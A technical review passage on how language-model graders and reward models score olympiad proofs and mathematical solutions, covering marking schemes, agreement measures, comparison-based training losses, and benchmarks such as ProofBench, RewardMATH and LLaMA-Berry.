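The new schemes kept less than half of the improvement, 48% for Gemini's and 37% for o3's. They came from the same prompt as the originals, so they were probably of similar quality, although some may have been worse. This suggests that more than half of the benefit came from sharing the experts' conventions. The rest is better evidence that graders need help with individual problems, since it remained when the scheme changed.

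The grader even ranked the three proofs for each problem slightly better with Gemini's new schemes. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the grader's order matches the experts' and −1 when it is the reverse, rose from 0.502 to 0.515. That difference is too small to matter, but the result suggests that two schemes can lead to the same ranking of proofs even when the marks differ.

When training a reward model, scoring consistently can matter as much as which scheme is used. A developer who labels half the solutions to a problem with one scheme and half with another adds noise to the labels even if both schemes are sensible.

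### Agreement on planted errors

Ospanov and colleagues tested a larger number of graders. Besides generating proofs with their TROJAN pipeline, they had people plant errors in reference solutions to the six 2025 USAMO problems. The resulting 48 solutions are part of Trojan-Bench. Two experts marked them, and 14 language models then tried to match the marks.

The main measure was again quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the disagreement between two graders with the disagreement that would arise by chance:

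κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the two marks for the same solution) / (average squared difference when every mark by one grader is paired with every mark by the other)

The kappa formula squares the differences, so a disagreement of four points counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one. Suppose an expert gives four solutions 0, 0, 7 and 7, while an automatic grader gives them 3, 3, 7 and 7. The average squared difference is 4.5 when the two marks for each solution are compared, and 18.5 when every expert mark is compared with every grader mark, so κ = 1 − 4.5/18.5 ≈ 0.76. A grader can therefore give three points to every worthless solution and still have a fairly high kappa, provided the expert's marks are far apart.

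Agreement between the two experts was also 0.76. They gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and were within one point on 85%, so people still disagree somewhat even with a marking scheme. Even with the scheme and reference solution, every language model scored below 0.70, which Ospanov and colleagues use as their minimum because it is an accepted threshold for automatic scoring in education. Without the scheme and reference solution, the best model reached only 0.53.

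That drop is large, but with a majority vote over 16 attempts, the two documents raised kappa by only 0.06 on average. Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, agreed more with the experts when they didn't have the documents, because they couldn't follow the reference solution and made up details about it. Like Llama's results on ProofBench, this suggests that a scheme mainly helps graders that can already read the proof.

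The test also has only six problems, with about eight solutions each. A grader that misunderstands one problem will lose agreement on all eight of its solutions, so small differences between models mean little. The problems date from 2025, and some models may have been trained on their solutions. This would make grading these problems without a reference solution easier than grading new ones.

Ospanov and colleagues tried to improve the results with MABGrader, which treats marking as a choice between the eight marks from 0 to 7. The language model first writes a justification for each mark. Acting as a judge, it then rates the fairness of one justified mark at a time. An algorithm selects which mark to rate next by adding a bonus to each mark's average rating so far. The bonus is larger for marks that the judge has rated less often, so the algorithm favors marks that look promising or remain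 uncertain.

For three of the four models compared, kappa was higher after 16 rounds than with ProofGrader's prompt and a majority vote over 16 attempts. It rose from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.27 to 0.35 for Kimi K2.5. It stayed at 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which already agreed best with the experts. Much of the improvement probably came from correcting generous marks, since Gemini's average bias fell from 1.33 points to 0.34 and Kimi's from 2.21 to 0.20.

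### Can language models write the schemes?

If every problem needs its own scoring scheme, people would have to write thousands of schemes to train a reward model on a broad set of problems. Few existing schemes are available to copy. When Ma and colleagues looked for examples written by human experts, they could use only those from the USEMO, an American olympiad, because other competitions don't publish theirs.

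They therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the schemes from the problem and its reference solutions. They prompted it to list checkpoints, deductions and items that earn no points, and to give at least 4 of the 7 points for the main idea and at most 3 for routine work. Two experts helped choose the model and the prompt by rating trial schemes from 0 to 3, where 3 means as good as an expert's. Experts judged about 85% of the schemes in the final dataset reasonable and high-quality.

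An 85% approval rate is good enough for a benchmark whose graders can ignore a bad scheme, but it is less reassuring for training. DeepSeekMath-V2 used 17,503 proof problems. If 15% of the schemes for a set that size were poor, about 2,600 problems would be affected. A poor scheme affects the score of every solution to its problem, so sampling more solutions doesn't average out the error.

The experts' main complaint was that many schemes gave credit for stating a lemma or formula without proving it or showing why it mattered. A generator could learn to collect those points by listing relevant theorems. They also complained that some schemes deducted points for small calculation errors, although the prompt forbade it.

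Another complaint was that the schemes followed the official solution too closely. One problem from the 2024 USEMO requires solvers to prove a bound. The official scheme gave credit for weaker bounds according to their strength, whatever the method. The generated scheme instead divided the points among the steps of the official solution. Its writer had seen only that solution and couldn't anticipate other ways to make progress.

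Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, dealt with this by starting from many solutions. They collected reference solutions from the Art of Problem Solving forum, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then worked through five steps:

1. Group the reference solutions by approach.
2. Find the group most similar to the proof that needs a mark.
3. Break a solution from this group into its main ideas and smaller steps.
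4. Divide 7 points among these steps to make a marking scheme.
5. Look for errors in the proof, including contradictions with the reference solution, and mark it with the scheme.

Two other ways to divide the points were also tried. In one, the model rated how hard each main idea was to think of, and harder ideas earned more points. In the other, points depended on milestones, intermediate results that a solver can reach by different routes.

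The researchers tested this on two sets of proofs that human experts had marked. One set covers 90 problems from IMO shortlists, and the other comes from MathArena, a platform that tests language models on recent mathematics competitions. The table gives the mean absolute error, followed by the weighted kappa.

| Information given to Gemini 2.5 Pro | MathArena | IMO shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 2.32, 0.36 | 1.76, 0.43 |
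| A similar reference solution | 2.27, 0.42 | 1.58, 0.55 |
| Reference solution and generated scheme | 1.49, 0.67 | 1.26, 0.70 |
| The same, with more points for harder ideas | 1.33, 0.72 | 1.19, 0.72 |
| The same, with points for milestones | 1.26, 0.73 | 1.20, 0.71 |

Without a reference solution or a marking scheme, the model made larger errors than a grader that always gives the average mark, which would be off by about 1.87 points on the MathArena proofs and 1.68 on the shortlist proofs. The reference solution helped only slightly on MathArena, while the generated marking scheme nearly doubled kappa compared with giving the model only the proof. Extra computation alone doesn't explain this, since averaging several attempts by the same grader brought no consistent improvement for most versions.

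These results partly answer the objection to the ProofBench experiment. The shortlist experts had used a general four-point scale, so the generated schemes couldn't reveal point values that the experts had agreed on. The schemes still raised kappa from 0.55, with a reference solution alone, to about 0.7. Experts may not need a written scheme because they can work out which steps are hard. The language model apparently needed to do that in a separate step, before it read the proof to grade it.

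The model also does most of the extra computation only once per problem. It can group and analyse the reference solutions and write the schemes in advance, and then needs only two steps for each new proof.

MathArena itself still relies on people. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper about the platform, says its graders wrote a scheme by hand for each of the ten problems in the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, an undergraduate contest. For the 2026 USAMO, a jury of language models marked the solutions, but team members then reviewed every one because such judges have known biases. Generated schemes can improve an automatic grader considerably, but the team doesn't yet trust automatic marks without a human check.

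### Unforeseen methods and new theorems

A grader doesn't need checkpoints to score a complete proof by an unexpected method. If every step is valid and the conclusion follows, it earns 7 points. An incomplete proof is harder to score. Suppose a solver tries induction on k for the polynomial problem and gets stuck in one case. The solver may have done most of the work, but none of the four checkpoints covers it.

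Ma and colleagues told their experts to use the scheme as a guide and to give credit for valid alternatives. In their standard instructions, they similarly told the automatic grader to match each step of an unfamiliar method to the checkpoint that plays the same role. This works if the new method has steps of the same kind, but a proof by induction may have no step that corresponds to the pigeonhole argument.

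They also tested strictly instructing the grader to follow the scheme literally and penalise deviations. The mean absolute error rose from 0.964 to 1.095 for o3, but fell from 1.342 to 1.231 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 1.367 to 1.266 for o4-mini. Ma and colleagues conclude that strong graders can apply a scheme flexibly, while weaker ones need firmer guidance.

A simpler explanation for much of this pattern is that strict instructions may have made the weaker graders less generous without making them better at judging proofs. The instructions lowered the average mark of all three graders by about the same amount, between 0.30 and 0.37 points. Gemini and o4-mini had been too generous, so this brought their marks closer to the experts', while o3 had been almost unbiased and became too harsh. All three also ranked the proofs for each problem less accurately under strict instructions.

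A geometry problem in IMO-Bench shows how badly an automatic grader can misscore a solution that uses an unforeseen method. A model's solution was quite different from the reference solution and the grading guidelines. Its key lemma was false because it omitted the condition that a certain segment must have a fixed slope. With that condition, the lemma was easy to prove and the rest of the solution was complete, so a human expert gave it 6 out of 7. The automatic grader gave it 0, labeling the argument fundamentally flawed. The grader correctly identified the lemma as false but misjudged how easily a reader could repair it.

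Such cases may be uncommon in competitions. According to Luong and colleagues, solutions rarely fall completely outside a marking scheme, which usually covers the one or two most common approaches. But the people who write competition problems know the main ways to solve them, so this may not hold for less familiar mathematics.

A new theorem may have no grading scheme. All the automatic methods described here start from a known solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed one to write the ProofBench schemes, the *RefGrader* method needs several to compare, and MABGrader uses one to judge its justifications. Ospanov and colleagues say that writing a good scheme without a reference solution is an open problem, and that their grader can't be used for tasks such as reviewing new theorems.

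A grader can check whether each step in an incomplete attempt at an unsolved problem is valid, but it can't reliably measure how much of the problem the attempt has solved, because no one can be sure which steps are the hard ones. The attempt may look nearly complete but lack the only difficult step, or it may contain a lemma that looks minor but turns out to be the key.

### When only complete proofs count

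One objection is that a strong reward model doesn't need a separate scoring standard for each problem. If it only has to separate complete, correct proofs from all others, partial credit is irrelevant and one standard of validity covers every problem.

There is good evidence that a grader can be useful without a separate scoring standard for each problem. In tests by Mahdavi and colleagues, even the grader without a scheme or reference solution separated MathArena proofs worth 6 or 7 points from the rest quite well. Most of its mistakes were on incomplete proofs, which it almost never gave less than 3 points. DeepSeekMath-V2 also learned from expert marks that used the same three levels for every problem, and it went on to solve five of the six 2025 IMO problems.

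Better generators make partial credit less important too. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO. When nearly every solution is complete, a grader mainly needs to find hidden errors, and a list of checkpoints helps little with that.

Deciding whether a proof is complete can still be difficult without extra information. On one problem from the 2022 Putnam competition, o3 graded a proof as essentially correct and gave it 7 points. Given the reference solution and grading scheme, it found that a key inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 largest disagreements of this kind and found that 80% involved polished proofs with fundamental errors. A stronger grader could find such errors, so these cases don't show that the standard for a complete proof changes from problem to problem.

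Even at the top of the scale, the choice between 6 and 7 can depend on taste and on the marking scheme, as Mahdavi and colleagues note. A developer who wants a reward model to accept only perfect proofs has to decide how much detail is enough. Accepting both 6 and 7 can reduce this problem.

The reply works less well when complete proofs are rare. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, had experts mark all 464, and then used different graders to pick the best proof for each problem. A grader that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect picked proofs that averaged 2.48 points out of 7. ProofGrader's picks averaged 4.14, close to the 4.62 that perfect choices would have achieved. Since even the best proofs averaged well below 7, many problems had no complete proof among the 16, and a correct-or-incorrect label cannot rank incomplete proofs.

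Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty when every proof in a group fails. A developer can set such problems aside until the generator improves. This avoids the need for marking schemes, but meanwhile the generator doesn't learn from the hardest problems. To use them earlier, the reward model has to identify which failed attempt made the most progress, and that depends on what makes that problem hard.

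## Why can accurate scores fail to identify the better solution?

Working out which of two failed attempts made more progress means comparing solutions to the same problem. A reward model can give almost the right mark to every solution and still get these comparisons wrong. Suppose it marks two solutions to an easy problem and two to a hard one, on the olympiad scale from 0 to 7:

| Solution | True mark | Predicted mark |
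|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, better solution | 7 | 6.4 |
| Easy problem, worse solution | 6 | 6.6 |
| Hard problem, better solution | 1 | 0.4 |
| Hard problem, worse solution | 0 | 0.6 |

Each prediction is off by only 0.6 points, and the correlation between the predicted and true marks is 0.98, where 1 is perfect. But the worse solution gets the higher score on both problems, so best-of-N selection picks it.

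To see why, split each mark into the average for its problem and the solution's deviation from that average:

mark = problem average + deviation

The true averages for the two problems are 6.5 and 0.5, and the predicted averages match them exactly. On each problem, the better solution's true mark is 0.5 above the average and the worse one's is 0.5 below, but the reward model scores the better solution 0.1 below the average and the worse one 0.1 above. Its scores therefore reflect how hard each problem is but rank the solutions in the wrong order. The scores still correlate highly with the true marks because differences between the problem averages account for 97% of the variance in the true marks.

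Best-of-N selection only compares solutions to the same problem. These solutions share the same problem average, so the highest-scoring one is the one furthest above that average, and getting the average right doesn't help identify the better solution. It doesn't help in GRPO either, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score.

A reward model can also select the better solution even when its marks are inaccurate. If it gives 3.2 to the better solution and 2.8 to the worse one on both problems, it always selects correctly, but its marks are off by 3 points on average and their correlation with the true marks is only 0.16. Similarly, on ProofBench, a different marking scheme moved o3's marks further from the experts' without worsening its ranking of the proofs.

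### Training on comparisons

Developers can train a reward model directly on which of two solutions is better. The usual method relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and turns a difference in scores into a probability. If r(x, y) is the score of solution y to problem x, then

P(y₁ is better than y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. For a training pair in which y₊ is the better solution and y₋ the worse one, the loss is

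−log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

which falls as the better solution's lead grows.

Now add a constant c(x) to the score of every solution to problem x. The constant can be different for each problem. The difference in scores becomes

[r(x, y₊) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₋) + c(x)] = r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)

so the loss stays the same for any choice of c(x). Comparisons between solutions to the same problem therefore can't determine these constants. Scores trained this way can rank the solutions to one problem, but a score of 5 on one problem and 2 on another doesn't mean that the first solution is more likely to be correct.

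Regression instead trains the reward model to predict the mark, usually with the squared error (r − mark)² as the loss. Classification trains it to predict whether a solution is correct, with the loss used for verifiers like Cobbe and colleagues'. Both losses change when all the scores for a problem shift by the same amount, so the scores should be comparable across problems.

However, a reward model can reduce both losses a lot just by learning which problems are easy. If 90% of the solutions to a problem are correct, giving every solution a score of 0.9 produces an average classification loss of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for giving every solution 0.5. But neither set of scores ranks any solution above another. The Bradley–Terry loss for equal scores is always 0.69, however easy the problem is.

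The two reward models in the example above show how much the choice of loss can matter:

| Measure | Accurate marks, wrong order | Inaccurate marks, right order |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true marks | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Mean squared error | 0.36 | 9.34 |
| Bradley–Terry loss | 0.80 | 0.51 |

Some uses do require comparable scores. A developer can't accept every solution above a fixed Bradley–Terry score, or use the scores to decide which problems need more attempts. Adding up the scores of solutions that share a final answer, as Uesato and colleagues did, is also unreliable. Suppose one solution gives the answer 14 and scores 2, while two solutions give the answer 7 and score 0.5 each. The totals are 2 and 1, so 14 wins. Adding 3 to every score leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, but the totals become 5 and 7, so the other answer wins.

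The Bradley–Terry model also complicates *LLaMA-Berry*'s contrast between absolute scores and preferences. A reward model trained this way scores each solution separately, but learns to do so entirely from preferences between solutions to the same problem. If it still ranks solutions badly, the cause could be poor labels, limited mathematical ability, or the fact that it doesn't compare solutions directly.

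### How much does the loss matter in practice?

In *AceMath*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared these losses for NVIDIA's mathematical reward models. They trained on 356,000 problems with six solutions each, some correct and some wrong. Their preferred version of the Bradley–Terry loss averages over every pair of a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem, so three correct and three wrong solutions give nine pairs.

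The table shows how often each reward model selected a solution with the right answer from eight candidates, averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Training loss | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all pairs for a problem together | 67.4% | 69.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, one pair at a time | 67.3% | not given |
| Correct-or-incorrect classification | 66.9% | 68.7% |
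| Regression | 66.8% | not given |

Majority voting reached 65.0%, and a perfect selector would have reached 77.2%. The Bradley–Terry losses did best, but by less than a point. Training on one pair at a time took 3.7 times as long for nearly the same result. Starting the 7-billion-parameter reward model from a different language model also lowered accuracy by about half a point, so the choice of loss function was not especially important.

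The design of the training data may explain why the differences were so small. Liu, Chen and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect solutions and removed problems whose solutions were all correct or all incorrect. A classifier therefore gains less from learning which problems are easy and has to learn to tell solutions apart. The labels were also only correct or incorrect. Partial marks for proofs can vary much more between problems, so the choice of loss could matter more there.

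More training data didn't reliably fix poor ranking either. On grade-school problems, reward models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters all improved steadily as training continued. On harder sets such as OlympiadBench, the smallest models barely improved, while larger ones improved more. More comparisons seem to help little when a reward model can't follow the mathematics.

### Overall and within-prompt agreement

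*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measures how far a language model's overall agreement with reference scores can differ from its ability to choose between responses. The main data are 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a platform where people compare chatbots, with four responses to each prompt from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100 for general quality, without giving an explanation. Mathematical results are in an appendix.

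Across all responses, the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.47. After subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores, the correlation was only 0.27. To measure the effect on selection, Landesberg calculated

recovery = (quality of the chosen response − quality of a random one) / (quality of the best response − quality of a random one)

averaging each quality over all prompts. Recovery is 0% if the scores are no better than a random choice and 100% if they always identify the best response. GPT-5's scores achieved 21.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 18.9% to 23.3%. They identified the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, when a random choice would do so about 25% of the time.

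As in the example with the easy and hard problems, most of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Landesberg also sketches a proof that the overall correlation alone can't determine recovery, because two sets of scores can have the same overall correlation while one recovers none of the possible gain and the other recovers all of it.

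The within-prompt correlation, ρ, is more informative. If quality and scores both follow normal distributions and there are no ties, a response that scores z standard deviations above its prompt's average is, on average, ρz standard deviations better than the average response. Choosing the top scorer therefore recovers a fraction ρ of the possible gain. For GPT-5 this predicts a recovery of 27%, not far above the 21% measured.

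Adjusting the scale of the scores doesn't help identify the better response, because an increasing function can't put a lower-scoring response ahead of a higher-scoring one. When Landesberg used such a function to fit several judges' scores to the reference scores, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery didn't improve.

A stronger judge can do much better with individual scores. In a separate test on 500 prompts, selecting by GPT-5.2's scores recovered 69.4% of the possible gain, compared with 18.6% for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. GPT-5.2's correlation was 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts. All five judges tested had a higher correlation overall than within prompts.

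### Ties

GPT-5 could give any whole-number score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them. As a result, 66.5% of pairs of responses to the same prompt had equal scores, compared with 16.1% for the reference scores. On 99% of prompts, at least two responses shared the highest score, so the final choice among them was random.

Twenty levels can be enough if the judge uses them to separate similar responses. In a simulation by Landesberg, rounding continuous scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while rounding to five levels lowered it to 40.8%. Rounding GPT-5's actual scores to 20 levels made almost no difference, but those scores already took only about 20 values, so this test can't show whether finer scores would have helped.

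Repeated scoring breaks many ties without adding much accuracy. When Landesberg averaged five scores from the judge for each response, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%. Accuracy on these 500 prompts rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

Ties can be even more common with a grader that only labels proofs correct or incorrect, because every failed proof gets the same score. This helps explain ProofGrader's advantage over such a grader.

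### What direct comparisons recovered

GPT-5 may have been able to tell many of the tied responses apart. To check, Landesberg asked it to pick the better response in each of 7,000 pairs, then compared its choices with the individual scores for the same pairs.

| Result | Individual scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
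| Agreement when a tie counts as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

When GPT-5 scored responses individually, it gave equal scores to both responses in 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed. When it compared the two responses directly, it almost always chose one, and it was right 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could therefore often recognise the better response even when it had scored both equally.

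This was easier than choosing among four responses, and 500 of the pairs contained a deliberately unhelpful response that was easy to reject. For the four-response task, Landesberg first combined the available comparisons for 3,741 prompts. Recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%, but hardly any prompts had comparisons for all six pairs of responses.

Individual scores did better than comparisons in a stricter test that used all six comparisons for every prompt. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery on 100 prompts was 26.2% with individual scores and 12.3% with comparisons. GPT-5's recovery on 40 prompts was 79.8% with individual scores and 68.6% with comparisons. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. Both samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is hard to compare with the 21.0% in the main study because it is so much higher.

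### The same measurements on mathematics

The appendix by Landesberg covers 512 problems from MATH, with 32 solutions to each and labels for whether each solution is correct.

| Measure | Chat prompts | MATH problems |
|---|---|---|
| Overall correlation | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Share of reference variance between prompts | 81% | 30% |
| Recovery | 21% | 30% |

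The overall correlation was much less misleading for mathematics. Most of the variance in correctness was between solutions to the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems couldn't raise the correlation as much. Recovery was still low, mainly because the judge was poor at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In a related test with four solutions per problem, 37% of pairs were tied and recovery was 31.8%.

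These results only partly support *LLaMA-Berry*. Individual scores were poor at comparing solutions to the same problem, but the gap between their overall and within-problem performance was not large. The size of that gap depends on which problems are tested. A test that mixed school exercises with olympiad problems would have more variance between problems, so overall correlation would be a worse guide to how well the scores select solutions.

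The MATH problems come from PPE, a set of tests for reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) warns that because PPE uses existing benchmarks, developers may already have used the same problems when building their models. Such contamination would probably inflate the results, so it is unlikely to explain the low recovery.

### From RewardBench to RewardMATH

Easy comparisons can make a judge look much better than it is. When Landesberg added the deliberately unhelpful responses to the chat data, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though it was no better at distinguishing the original four responses.

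A similar problem affected the mathematics part of RewardBench, a widely used test in which a reward model must pick the better of two responses. For each problem, a person wrote the correct solution, and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human preferences wrote the wrong one. Several reward models from 2024 scored about 95% or higher. AIMS's *RewardBench*, a page from a Stanford lab, now lists the full benchmark as saturated.

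One problem is to find the smallest positive k that makes 240k a perfect cube. The human solution reaches the correct answer, 900, in two short lines. The wrong solution takes eight steps and miscounts the factors of 2 in 240, so it reaches 225. A reward model could rank this pair correctly by scoring the shorter solution higher, without checking either one.

*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardMATH to make the comparison harder. A language model rewrites the correct human solution so that it looks more like the wrong ones. The reward model must then score the rewrite above nine wrong solutions from various models, which would happen 10% of the time by chance.

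Reward models that scored very high on the RewardBench problems did badly on RewardMATH. Liu, Chen and colleagues report that ArmoRM scored 98.7% on the RewardBench problems and 20.5% on RewardMATH. The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model fell from 95.1% to 34.0%, and the 7-billion-parameter version from 94.9% to 37.3%.

Ties were a serious problem for language models acting as judges. According to *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, most of them gave correct and wrong solutions the same score and scored close to zero on RewardMATH. GPT-4o did better, but reached only 26.0%.

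### More candidates or unfamiliar solutions?

RewardMATH changes both the style of the solutions and the number of wrong candidates, so the fall in accuracy has at least two causes. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested these changes separately.

In the table, the first column of results compares human-written correct solutions from RewardBench with wrong ones from GPT-4. The next three compare correct solutions rewritten by GPT-4o with one, three or nine wrong solutions from a varied group of models. The last column shows how often the reward model picked a correct answer from 64 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter generator. All figures are percentages.

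| Reward model | RewardBench pair | One wrong | Three wrong | Nine wrong | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 98.7 | 67.5 | 40.2 | 20.5 | 37.8 |
| Skywork-Reward | 97.8 | 68.9 | 43.1 | 20.1 | 39.4 |
| OASST | 95.1 | 50.6 | 21.4 | 7.0 | 26.2 |
| InternLM2, 7B | 94.9 | 75.1 | 55.1 | 37.3 | 46.0 |
| Skywork process reward model | 79.9 | 86.1 | 72.9 | 55.1 | 56.2 |
| Qwen process reward model, 7B | 66.4 | 88.9 | 74.4 | 59.4 | 52.8 |

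Changing the solutions, while still comparing one correct solution with one wrong one, lowered ArmoRM's accuracy by 31 points and InternLM2's by 20. Comparing the correct solution with nine wrong ones instead lowered their accuracy by another 47 and 38 points. This second drop is larger partly because the test is stricter, since random guessing would succeed 10% of the time rather than 50%.

InternLM2's score could fall from 75.1% on single comparisons to 37.3% on sets of nine without the reward model getting any worse at individual comparisons. If it had a 75.1% chance of ranking the correct solution above each wrong one, and the nine results were independent, it would get all nine right only 7.6% of the time (0.751⁹). It actually did so 37.3% of the time, because a correct solution that beats one wrong solution is more likely to beat the others.

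Changing the solutions gives better evidence that some reward models had relied on superficial features. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the rewritten ones 407. Rewriting the correct solutions while keeping GPT-4's wrong ones reduced OASST's accuracy from 95.1% to 20.2%, so this reward model had probably been favouring short solutions. The same change barely affected the two process reward models in the table, Skywork (79.9% to 80.0%) and Qwen (66.4% to 65.2%). Their accuracy rose only when the wrong solutions came from the varied group of models instead of GPT-4, and it rose by about the same amount whether the correct solutions were human-written or rewritten.

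RewardBench's pairs were also a poor guide to best-of-N selection. ArmoRM scored 32 points higher than the Qwen process reward model on these pairs but selected the right answer 15 points less often. Testing with one wrong solution from the varied group ranks the six reward models in almost the same order as best-of-64 selection does. Adding more wrong solutions makes the test harder, but much of what makes it more useful is removing the differences in style.

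*RM-Bench* (2024) tested the effect of style more directly. In its hardest comparisons, where the wrong response is presented more appealingly, one of the best reward models at the time gave the correct mathematical solution the higher score in only 28.4% of cases. Chance would give 50%, so style often affected the model's scores more than correctness did.

### Results since the early benchmarks

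Some later reward models improved on the low RewardMATH scores from earlier in 2024. By the end of that year, Liu, Chen and colleagues reported 68.9% for their 72-billion-parameter reward model and 68.5% for one of the same size from Qwen. Both still failed to rank the correct solution first on almost a third of the problems.

Results from 2025 are more encouraging for ordinary comparisons. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward gave a wrong solution the higher score in 136 of 4,919 evaluations, or 2.76%. On the easier GSM8K problems, the worst reward model tested had an error rate above 12%. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested whether changes to the wording or structure of the examples made reward models less reliable. Most held up well on mathematics, although some had clear weaknesses on the harder problems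 in RewardBench 2. Stable scores can still be wrong, because a reward model can make the same mistakes before and after a change in wording.

Reward models still struggle with harder comparisons. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) paired a random correct solution to each GSM8K problem with the wrong solution that the reward model scored highest. The scores of correct and wrong solutions overlapped substantially, and a non-trivial share of correct solutions scored below wrong ones to the same problem. The researchers kept a pair for their test set only if the correct solution scored at least 2 points higher, so the test set excludes pairs that the reward model ranked wrongly.

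A low error rate on ordinary pairs may not be enough when there are many solutions to choose from, because a single convincing wrong solution can outscore the correct one. If a correct solution has a 97% chance of outscoring each wrong one, and the comparisons are independent, it has a 15% chance of outscoring all of 63 wrong solutions (0.97⁶³). The real chance is probably higher, because the comparisons aren't independent.

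## Do pairwise comparisons work better than individual scores?

A reward model that compares two solutions directly can look for the line where they diverge and judge that, without having to keep its scores consistent from one solution to the next. Landesberg found that GPT-5 could often pick the better of two responses after giving both the same score, and *LLaMA-Berry* tries to exploit this kind of effect. But each comparison covers only two solutions, so a system with 16 solutions needs many comparisons and a rule for combining the results.

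### LLaMA-Berry's method

Zhang and colleagues combine a pairwise reward model with a search. The generator writes a solution, criticises it and rewrites it, and the search program stores all the versions in a tree in which every node is a complete solution. To decide which solution to rewrite next, the program favours those with high values and adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried. The values come mainly from this procedure:

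1. **Comparison.** The reward model, a language model with 2 billion parameters, reads the problem and two solutions and answers whether the first is better than the second. The program reads off the probability of "Yes".
2. **Preference matrix.** For each pair, the program records a win (1) if this probability is at least 0.5 and a loss (0) otherwise.
3. **Transitive closure.** If A beats B and B beats C, the program records that A beats C. It continues until there are no more wins to add.
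4. **Borda count.** The program counts how many other solutions each solution beats, and ranks the solutions by this number.
5. **Quantile score.** With n solutions, each one gets 1 − (rank − 1)/(n − 1), so the top solution scores 1 and the bottom one scores 0.

The quantile score makes up 90% of a solution's value. The other 10% comes from comparing the solution with its own rewrites.

Suppose there are four solutions. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and all three beat D:

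| Solution | Beats, before closure | Wins | Beats, after closure | Wins | Quantile score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, D | 2 | B, C, D | 3 | 1 |
| B | C, D | 2 | A, C, D | 3 | 1 |
| C | A, D | 2 | A, B, D | 3 | 1 |
| D | none | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Because A beats B and B beats C, closure adds a win for A over C. It adds a reverse win for each of the other two pairs in the same way. Each solution then has a win and a loss against each of the others, so all three tie for first place.

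In this example the three solutions already had equal numbers of wins, so closure did no harm. But when a single mistake creates a cycle, closure can erase the whole ranking. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D, and the reward model gets five of the six pairs right but wrongly ranks D above A. Before closure, A and B have two wins each, and C and D have one each. But A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, so after closure every solution beats every other one.

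Zhang and colleagues break ties by comparing the reward model's confidence that A is better than B with its confidence that B is better than A. This works for two tied solutions, but in a cycle of three the check can reproduce the cycle, and the final order then depends on how the program sorts.

The pseudocode in their appendix, however, tracks losses as well as wins and overwrites earlier results, so the cycle of A, B and C doesn't produce a tie. Whichever of the three the program handles first ends up second, behind the solution that beat it. This arbitrary order does little damage if cycles are rare, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how often they occurred.

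They also prove that the ranking converges to the true one as the number of comparisons per pair grows. The proof assumes that repeated comparisons are independent and that each is more likely than not to favour the better solution. But their reward model computes the same probability whenever it is given the same two solutions in the same order, so repeating a comparison can't correct a mistake.

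### Results from 2024

*LLaMA-Berry* reported 75.3% on MATH and 55.1% on OlympiadBench with Llama 3.1 8B as the generator and 16 rounds of search. The generator alone scored 47.2% and 15.4%. The full system solved 8 problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 1 for GPT-4 Turbo and 25 for OpenAI's o1. These were strong results for a model of this size in 2024, but by 2026 the best generators could write nearly perfect proofs for the much harder USAMO.

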